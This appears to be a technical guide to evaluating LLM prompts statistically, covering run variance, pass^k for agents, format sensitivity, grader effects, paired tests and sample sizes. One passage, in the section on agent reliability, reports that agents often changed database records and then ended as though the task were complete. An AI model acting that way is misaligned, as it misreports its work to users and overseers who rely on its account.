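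Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a precise result with fewer runs, unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose each answer in the example is a single token with one likely alternative. At temperature zero, the cases with a 90% pass rate would always pass. Those at 50% would each give the same answer every time, and perhaps half of them would give the right one. The average would rise from 70% to 75%. The standard error would be 4.3 points regardless of the number of runs, because the randomness within cases would have become a difference between cases. Wang measured a similar shift on a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

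### Choosing a pass standard

The example prompt passes 70% of the time on average, but its score over ten runs depends heavily on what counts as a pass.

| A case passes if | Expected share of cases | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run is right | 100% | Software can check each output and keep a good one |
| At least six runs are right | 69% | The product asks several times and uses the majority answer |
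| At least nine runs are right | 37% | Occasional errors are acceptable, as they would be from a person |
| All ten runs are right | 17% | A single error does serious harm |

The last figure, 17%, is the average of $0.9^{10}$ (about 0.35) and $0.5^{10}$ (about 0.001). The uses in the last three rows follow Meincke and colleagues, who consider the first standard useful for developing AI systems but generally unsuitable for judging how well one will work in practice, since a model can pass it while being wrong 99 times out of 100. The standard makes sense for code that has its own tests, because the software can discard every program that fails.

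For a product that runs once on each request, the average pass rate is often the right measure. If that rate is 70% and the shop receives 1,000 messages similar to its test cases, it should expect about 300 wrong categories, whether the errors fall on a few kinds of message or on all of them. The stricter standards matter when somebody relies on the same task being done correctly every time, such as preparing a report each morning.

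Whether a case counts as "always right" also depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs instead of ten, almost none of the example's cases would be right every time. Even a case that passes all ten runs could have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 passes out of 100, the limit is 3%. If an error would be serious, the specification should therefore state the highest acceptable failure rate, so that the developer can work out how many runs are needed to check it.

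### Repeated success by agents

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Each step is a chance for runs to diverge, and the task may end with a refund or a changed booking that is hard to reverse. Researchers therefore often report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. It came from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. If $\theta_i$ is the true success rate on task $i$ of $M$ tasks:

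$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i^k$$

The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Nobody knows the true success rates, so pass^k has to be estimated. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the standard estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight successes in ten runs, where the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is $0.8^8$, or 17%. The estimate is right on average over many tasks, but it is unreliable for a single task because it jumps from 2% to 20% to 100% as successes rise from eight to nine to ten.

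Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program compared the final state of the database with the required one, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an unnecessary change. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed at least once |
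|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, higher than the 13.4% in the table, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then contributes $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, instead of 0%. They chose this method because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so can't distinguish between weak models. However, their method tends to overstate reliability.

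GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. GPT-6 Astra always passed 231 tasks, never passed 147 and was inconsistent on the other 129. Kimi-K3 was inconsistent on 408. As with the shop's messages, tasks that always fail may lack an instruction or tool, while the agent is already able to do the inconsistent ones.

Across 12 of the models, in 81% of failed runs the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended as though the task were complete. A user would often not know about the failure, and a second attempt would start from a database that the first had already altered. These problems limit the value of retries, which would otherwise make Kimi-K3 look better.

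The runs varied both because of the agent's own randomness and because another model played the customer and worded its messages differently each time. The test therefore measured reliability over slightly different conversations. This is closer to normal use than repeating an identical conversation, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

On harder tasks, one successful run is especially weak evidence that later runs will succeed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each agent task five times. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time.

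Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures scores consistency separately from success by averaging $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. The 100 cases in the earlier example would average 0.32. A prompt that never worked would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate.

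## The same prompt in many formats

A prompt's score can change when a developer alters a detail that seems irrelevant to the task, such as a colon or a capital letter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only such details and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points on a single task. The models they tested are obsolete, but researchers still cite the study as evidence of prompt sensitivity, meaning that a model's performance tends to depend on how a prompt is worded or laid out.

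### Changing only the layout

Sclar and colleagues generated prompt formats from a small grammar. Each field in a prompt has a label, a separator and a slot for text, as in "Passage: {text}". The grammar varies the separator, the label's capitalization, the spacing between fields and the style of any numbering, such as (A), [B] or Roman numerals. The label's wording stays the same, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Further rules exclude odd-looking combinations, such as a line break after every label but none between fields.

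They drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instruction and the worked examples fixed. If $m(p_i)$ is the accuracy of format $p_i$, the spread for a task is:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

The median spread in accuracy between formats was 7.5 points across several open models, and the 76-point spread came from LLaMA-2-13B. In a task that asked for the type of stereotype in a passage, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

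The 320 formats considered per task for GPT-3.5 were too many to test in full, so the search algorithm, FormatSpread, uses half its test runs to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. At each step it draws a random value from the accuracies that are still plausible for each format, then tests the format with the highest draw (or the lowest, in the second half) on another batch of cases. Most of the test runs therefore go to formats that might be the best or worst. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats found was 6.4 points, but a quarter of tasks had a spread of at least 14.8, and the largest was 56.

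These results gave developers little help in choosing a format. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Making small changes in a promising direction didn't help either. Over two successive changes to a format, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, which is what random ordering would produce.

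Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, $h$, which it transforms layer by layer. If two prompts with the same meaning produce lists that differ by a small amount $\Delta h$, the difference in the log probability of the next token $y$ has an approximate upper limit:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

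The first factor measures how steeply the log probability responds to changes in $h$. In the small models that Liu and Chu tested, $\Delta h$ grew from layer to layer even though the prompts meant the same thing, so the limit stayed high. A high limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one. It therefore explains why the same answer isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict which formatting changes, such as a colon, will matter.

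### Graders that create apparent sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. One checked whether the output began with the expected answer. The other took the valid option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity came from scoring methods like these.

They tested four small open models (LLaMA 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. One multiple-choice template specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]". Another numbers the options from 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". Under the first template, a model that would answer correctly may well begin its reply with "I", so the probability of the bare option letter is a poor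 guide to its choice.

Their first measure was the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% when they compared token probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then gave the same task to a model grader, which saw the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They also report a 17-point range with the model grader, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.4 points apart, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

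The second measure was whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. This had been a worry since an earlier study of 20 models and 39 tasks, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises, found that paraphrasing a prompt could change the ranking. For $K$ models, Spearman's rank correlation between two templates is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. Hua and colleagues averaged the correlation over all pairs of templates.

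| Benchmark | Models compared | Original scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | None available | 0.81 |

The higher figures they emphasise for the first three benchmarks, such as 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, include the three commercial models. Those models were clearly better than the others on ARC-Challenge, and a ranking is easier to preserve when some gaps are wide. The table is fairer because it compares the same models under both kinds of scoring.

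Scoring can be stable across templates without a model grader. MATH's original scoring code, which simplifies mathematical expressions and recognises equivalent ones, was as stable as the model grader.

The older study contains signs of the same problem. With exact matching, Sclar and colleagues found that a format's accuracy was closely tied to how often the model gave any valid answer. The result for the example with the colons reversed, at 61% with them and 33% without. If the better format depends on the scoring method, the scores can't measure only how well the model handled the task. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative of the models in the 2023 study, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when they switched to a model grader.

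### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This seems right for average scores but too strong for individual answers. To check the model grader, three people marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the replies were all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat that as high agreement, but the template changed whether the answer was right on more than a quarter of the questions, and on almost half of those from GPQA Diamond. The averages hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out, as they did when researchers changed the politeness of a prompt.

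Whether a rigid grader is wrong depends on what will receive the output, as with capital letters in the online shop's category names. If the shop's software accepts only "Fault", a model grader that passed "I have chosen Fault" would hide a real failure. But if a person reads the replies, exact matching would report a failure where there is none. Reading the template and the grader side by side often reveals such a mismatch before any tests are run.

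A model grader also has a prompt, and its judgments may depend on that prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of an instruction to choose the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same response under both wordings on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did on seven. Matching a reply to a reference answer is easier, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge with a different model as the grader. Their evidence doesn't extend to tasks without a reference answer, such as writing a reply to a customer.

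### Evidence from 2026

Clinical questions are a good test because small changes in wording can matter to a patient. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each, such as by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three other models checked that each rewording and its original implied each other. After further review by model graders and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

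The researchers tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer on average, and 15% to 37% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse under at least one wording. Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, while expanding abbreviations had little effect. Medical training didn't reliably help.

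They read each answer from token probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. That criticism matters less here because the template, the options and the final "Answer:" never changed, so the rewording itself must have shifted the probabilities. A bigger limitation is that the models were small and compressed to save memory. Without compression, the share of unstable questions for LLaMA 3.1 8B on one dataset fell from 20% to 12%.

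In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) included two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning). They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded how many points accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
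| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so these drops include some variation between runs, and picking the worst change makes them look larger. Even so, the top row suggests that large models are still sensitive to messy input. Having Claude reason before answering reduced its average drop on three of the most harmful changes only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Claude's result for paraphrases is much more reassuring, and is consistent with the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found.

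Newer models have since overtaken both and may well be less sensitive to format. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger ones and those fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive. But they measured changes in how combinations of words affected the model's internal score for the right answer, and those effects often shifted while the output stayed the same. A developer can reasonably expect small format effects on average from a current model, but still has to measure them for a particular prompt.

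### Comparing two prompts across formats

Suppose the shop has two prompts for sorting messages, A and B. The developer tests each in five formats on the same 200 messages, with 20 runs per message so that variation between runs has little effect. These scores are invented:

| Format | Prompt A | Prompt B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon after "Message" | 78% | 85% | +7 |
| "MESSAGE" in capitals | 84% | 76% | −8 |
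| Line break after "Message" | 81% | 82% | +1 |
| Categories in a numbered list | 74% | 79% | +5 |
| Message in quotation marks | 83% | 83% | 0 |
| Average | 80% | 81% | +1 |

A developer who had tried only A with the numbered list and B with the colon would have seen an 11-point improvement and credited it to B's wording. Using the same format for both prompts isn't enough, because A scores 8 points higher in capitals and B scores 7 points higher with the colon. The average difference is 1 point. If the five formats are a random sample of those the developer might have used, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +8, so the test doesn't show which prompt is better.

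Researchers often leave such uncertainty out. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To report a range over wording variants (versions of a prompt that ask for the same thing in different words or layouts), a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Write the variants before seeing any scores, and have someone check that they ask for the same thing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, call their rewrites semantically equivalent, but some add hedges such as "roughly", which can change what counts as a good answer.
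2. Run every variant on the same cases, with a grader that accepts whatever the product would accept. Count invalid outputs separately from wrong answers.
3. Run one unchanged variant as many times as there are variants. In the earlier example of 100 cases with an average pass rate of 70%, five single runs of an identical prompt would typically have a spread of about 10 points, as large as prompt A's spread in the table.
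4. Report the average, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of variants. When comparing prompts, also report the difference within each format.

The number of variants matters because adding more can widen the spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow this way, so it is better for comparing tests of different sizes. For prompt A, the report might read "80% on average over five formats, from 74% to 84%, with a standard deviation of 4 points".

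The shop will deploy only one format, and Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer can choose one that works well enough. The obvious choice here is B with the colon, but its 85% is the best of ten scores, so the developer should confirm it on held-out messages. The developer should also test several formats again when the model changes.

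## Five versions of a prompt compared on three tasks

Most edits to a prompt, unlike changes of layout, are meant to alter what it asks for. An instruction that fixes one behaviour can damage another. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) looked for such damage by adding general advice to prompts for three tasks.

The first task was to extract data from texts such as invoices and support tickets and return it as JSON, a standard format that programs can read. The second was to answer questions from supplied sources, with citations. The third was to follow instructions about form, such as a set number of bullet points, and to refuse certain requests. Each task had 30 test cases. Code graded every output, and a case passed only if all its checks succeeded. The models were compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are both small and old, and they ran on a desktop computer.

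Commey compared five versions of each prompt:

- Baseline: the task's own prompt with a minimal system prompt.
- Wrapper: the baseline plus a short text about following instructions.
- Rules: the baseline plus general rules at the end of the user's message.
- Full: the baseline plus a complete "improved" system prompt.
- Preserving: the baseline plus general guidance that explicitly upholds the task's own requirements, such as replying only in JSON.

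The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

| Model | Task | Baseline | Wrapper | Rules | Full | Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 | Citations | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 | Instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Citations | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

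The full system prompt raised Llama 3's extraction score from 0 to 28 and Qwen's from 4 to 30, but it cut Qwen's citation score from 26 to 16. The general rules cut that score to 9. An earlier version of the paper lists "cite sources using bracket notation" among the rules in the improved system prompt, so a reader would probably have expected citations to improve. The preserving version was meant to avoid conflicts with the task, but Llama 3 scored 16 on citations with both that version and the full one.

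The extraction gains depend heavily on the grader. In the earlier version of the paper, the grader could extract JSON from surrounding text. With Llama 3, the baseline prompt passed all 20 extraction cases and the improved prompt passed 18. In the current version, the whole reply must be JSON, and the baseline passes none of 30. The stricter check is probably the main reason for the drop, because the baseline's replies often wrapped the JSON in Markdown or explanations, but the cases also changed. Commey takes the result as evidence that a minimal prompt is inadequate when the format is strict, not that general advice is good in itself.

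Commey acknowledges several other limits. Each case ran only once per version, and a program generated many of the cases as variations on templates. The citation checks look for markers and expected words, so an answer can pass even if its sources don't support it. One person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, and a better baseline might have reduced or reversed some of the differences. The study therefore shows that an addition can help one task and hurt another, but not how often this happens.

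### What 30 cases can show

Chance could explain many of the differences in the table. A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. Llama 3's baseline passed 0 of 30 extraction cases, so its standard error is zero and its interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 30 failures don't prove that the prompt can never succeed.

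The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate over $n$ cases, the interval contains every true rate $p$ for which

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

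For 0 passes out of 30, the interval runs from 0% to 11.4%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true pass rates. Even with 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, were also too narrow. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones.

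Qwen's citation scores of 26 and 9 have Wilson intervals of 70% to 95% and 17% to 48%. These don't overlap, so the difference is clear. Llama 3's scores of 19 and 16 on the same task have intervals of 46% to 78% and 36% to 70%, which mostly overlap. A difference of three cases out of 30 is too small to show that the full system prompt made that model perform worse.

These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because half of the citation cases are template variations and so aren't independent.

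One system can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared models on 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The intervals for Gemini and Grok overlapped, but of the 23 descriptions that only one of them classified correctly, Gemini got 17 right. A split that uneven would be fairly unusual if the models were equally accurate.

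### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

Calculating a separate interval for each prompt treats the scores as if they came from different test cases. When both prompts are tested on the same cases, comparing their results case by case cancels out much of the difference in difficulty.

Suppose the online shop runs its old and new prompts on the same 200 messages, with these invented results:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
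|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 141 | 9 |
| Old prompt fails | 18 | 32 |

The new prompt fixes 18 messages and breaks 9, so the pass rate rises from 75% to 79.5%. The 173 messages on which the prompts agree don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 27. If the edit made no difference overall, each of those would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 in either direction:

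$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{27}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{27} \approx 0.12$$

An edit with no overall effect would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. By the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05, the shop hasn't shown that the new prompt is better.

An interval for the gain is more informative than the p-value. If $f$ cases are fixed and $b$ are broken out of $n$, the gain is $g = (f-b)/n$, and its standard error is

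$$\sqrt{\frac{(f+b)/n - g^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +9.6 points. The new prompt could be much better and is unlikely to be more than slightly worse. If each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 200 messages and the pass rates had not changed, the interval would run from −3.7 to +12.7 points. The shop would then need about 2.6 times as many messages for each prompt to match the precision of the paired comparison.

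The exact version of McNemar's test, used above, is overcautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, examined 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. A test at the 5% level can raise a false alarm in up to 5% of trials, but the exact test averaged only 2%, so it also misses real differences more often than necessary. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate did not exceed 5% in any of the scenarios. For the shop, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.087, so the conclusion is the same.

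*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements and a version with a "continuity correction" for 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The library also reports an interval for the paired difference, which a developer should look at first.

A developer should report fixes and breaks separately, as *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) does in its comparison of ways to present multiple-choice questions. A net gain of nine cases could come from nine fixes and no breaks, with an exact p-value of 0.004, or from 109 fixes and 100 breaks. The second result would be no evidence of improvement, even though the edit had changed the outcome of 209 cases.

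Commey's table gives only totals, but these limit the possible paired results. Qwen's baseline failed four citation cases, so the general rules can have fixed at most four. If they fixed all four, they must have broken 21 others for the score to fall from 26 to 9. That split is the weakest evidence the totals allow, and its exact p-value is still 0.0009. For Llama 3's fall from 19 to 16, the strongest possible evidence is three breaks and no fixes, which has a p-value of 0.25.

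### How many cases a five-point gain needs

The chance of detecting a real improvement is called the power of a test, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the power of a paired comparison depends on the number of cases, the size of the difference, and how often the two systems agree. If $d$ is the share of cases on which the prompts disagree and $g$ is the true gain, the number of cases needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

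$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

For a gain of five points, this gives:

| Share of cases on which the prompts disagree | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 13.5% (as in the shop's test) | 420 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 30% | 940 |

If the developer tested each prompt on separate cases and the pass rates were 75% and 80%, they would need about 1,090 cases per prompt. Some disagreements come only from variation between runs, so averaging several runs of each case can reduce the number of cases needed.

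Commey suggests using roughly 400 to 600 cases to detect a five-point difference, which fits a paired comparison in which the prompts disagree on 13% to 19% of cases. Commey also recommends keeping a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change but large enough to detect regressions "with statistical confidence", though a set of that size can reliably detect only large regressions. Even with 200 cases, if two prompts disagree on 13.5% of them, the difference must be about seven points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

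It's safer to fix the number of cases beforehand. Adding cases a few at a time and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 makes a false success more likely, because each look at the results is another chance to get a low p-value by luck.

### Trying many edits

Testing many edits creates the same problem. If a developer tests 20 edits that do nothing, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

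To apply Holm's method, a common correction, the developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and the developer stops at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole group to at most 5%. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* made four comparisons, including one between Gemini and Grok. Holm's method raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.035 to 0.104.

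Commey's table contains 24 comparisons with a baseline. Six would pass Holm's method whatever the split between fixes and breaks. These are five gains in extraction and the fall in Qwen's citation score under the general rules. The fall from 26 to 16 under the full system prompt might also pass, depending on the split. None of the changes in instruction following can pass, including Llama 3's rise from 20 to 24.

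A correction for chance doesn't remove effects that are real but too small to matter. Benjamin Bodner found such effects in the study behind *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*. A decision model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Bodner screened about 60 ways of changing the request to one such model, Jev, then retested the most important ones.

To check the screening rule, Bodner also ran it on 53 edits with no useful content. An edit passed if the 90% interval for the change in the log probability of the right answer excluded zero, if it changed more answers than sending the identical request twice did, and if the direction of change was the same under two wordings of the question. Twelve of the 53 passed as apparent improvements or harms. Bodner attributes this to tiny real effects of a text's surface form. The screen had enough data to detect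 these effects, but they wouldn't matter to a developer.

Bodner then required the average log probability to change by at least 0.04, or about 4% in the probability itself. None of the 53 edits met this threshold, but Bodner had set it just above their largest effects, and describes this as circular. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance what size of gain would be worthwhile, or by setting the threshold on one group of empty edits and checking it on another.

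For each of ten retest runs, Bodner fixed a plan with the test items, the comparisons and the rules for passing before sending any requests. A cryptographic hash of each plan, which changes if anyone edits the file, shows that the plan stayed the same. It doesn't show when Bodner wrote the plan, and only one plan was in a public archive before its run began. Bodner used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons within each run, but not across all ten.

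A small or noisy test can miss a real improvement, so the planned tests of wording had to show more than the lack of a significant one. Bodner chose two percentage points as the smallest change in accuracy worth acting on, and tested whether the data could rule out anything larger in either direction. Personas and polite openings both passed this test on 2,400 items that the study hadn't used before. Five personas changed accuracy by an average of −0.3 points (90% interval −1.0 to +0.3), and five polite openings changed it by −0.1 points (−0.5 to +0.4).

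The effect could still be slightly above zero. Compared with a neutral opening of the same length, personas and politeness together scored 1.1 points higher, with an interval of −0.02 to +2.2. Bodner tried seven other decision models, and the data ruled out an effect larger than two points for only four of them. These models choose from a fixed list and don't write replies, so the result doesn't show that tone is unimportant in a chatbot prompt.

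Bodner also estimated how often a small test picks the better of two designs. With 100 to 200 items, the test picked correctly 79% to 97% of the time when the gain was large, but only 56% to 64% of the time when the designs were about 0.8 points apart, which is not much better than chance. These figures are optimistic because the small samples came from the same data that determined which design was really better. However, choosing wrongly between nearly equal designs does little harm. The design that the small test picked was within one point of the best 84% to 95% of the time.

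Bodner also tested edits that help some categories and hurt others, by giving real effects a random sign in each category so that the true average was zero. Tests that treated every item as independent still reported an overall effect 38% to 46% of the time, instead of 5%. Treating each category as a unit reduced this to below 9%. The problem arises when a developer wants to draw conclusions about categories that aren't in the test. The shop has four fixed categories and can look at the results for each.

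### Deciding whether to adopt a change

A regression suite is the set of cases that a developer reruns after every change to the prompt or model. It needs to cover every task the prompt serves, including those a change wasn't meant to affect. Commey recommends storing the cases with the prompt under version control and recording where each case came from. The result for each case is also worth saving, since two totals aren't enough for a paired comparison.

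Before running the tests, the developer can set a rule with three conditions:

1. On the task that the edit is meant to improve, the interval for the paired gain lies entirely above zero, or above whatever gain would justify a longer or more complicated prompt.
2. On every other task, the results rule out a loss larger than a set limit, such as three points.
3. Someone has read every case that the edit broke, and none of them violates a requirement that the specification treats as absolute.

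The second condition takes more cases than developers may expect. If an edit breaks none of 30 cases, the Wilson interval still allows a true breakage rate of up to 11%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 125 cases with no breaks. Commey's suites are therefore too small to show that any of the additions was harmless.

Qwen's results with the full system prompt meet the first condition for extraction but clearly fail the second, because the citation score fell by ten cases. If the two tasks run separately, the developer can use the full version for extraction and keep the baseline for citations. If one assistant has to do both, it would be better to put the JSON instructions only in the extraction requests and rerun all the suites.

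The shop's new prompt doesn't meet the first condition, because its interval includes zero. The shop could test it on several hundred more messages, or treat the choice as a near-tie and keep whichever prompt is shorter and easier to maintain. Adopting the new prompt may be reasonable if it is shorter, since the interval makes a loss of more than about half a point unlikely.

Whatever the shop chooses, someone should read the nine broken messages. Rerunning them a few times with both prompts will show which failures are consistent regressions and which happened by chance. If six of the nine are complaints about damaged parcels that the new prompt files under Delivery, adding one sentence to the prompt may fix all six. But if one is from a customer whose kettle caught fire, and the new prompt consistently files it under Other, the shop should fix that before adopting the prompt, even if the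 overall gain is real.

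## Whether reading a prompt predicts its effect

A paired test can need several hundred labelled messages to detect a five-point improvement. If an experienced developer could tell which of two prompts would do better by reading them, most of that work would be unnecessary. Researchers have mostly studied this ability indirectly, by measuring the effects of instructions that look helpful, useless or harmful.

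### Misleading instructions and odd prompts

Early results suggested that reading a prompt was almost useless for predicting its effect. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for deciding whether one statement follows from another. Some described the task properly. Others set a different task, such as asking whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. Given between 4 and 256 examples in each template, the models learned as fast with the irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction. Misleading instructions had mixed effects, but with 16 examples GPT-3, the largest model, did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant templates.

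The examples probably explain much of this, since a model that has seen dozens of correct answers hardly needs a description of the task. Without examples, most of the models were only slightly better than chance. The exception was the T0 family, which was trained to follow written instructions. Its most broadly trained member, T0++, was the only model whose results differed significantly between all the categories of template. Of the models tested, it is also the most similar to current ones.

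Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested 60 combinations of "positive thinking" phrases, such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!", on up to 100 school mathematics problems. With step-by-step reasoning on all 100, Llama2-70B scored 63% without a system message and between 62% and 70% with the various phrases. The smaller Llama2-13B scored 47% without a system message and between 41% and 49% with the phrases. On average, the phrases helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one.

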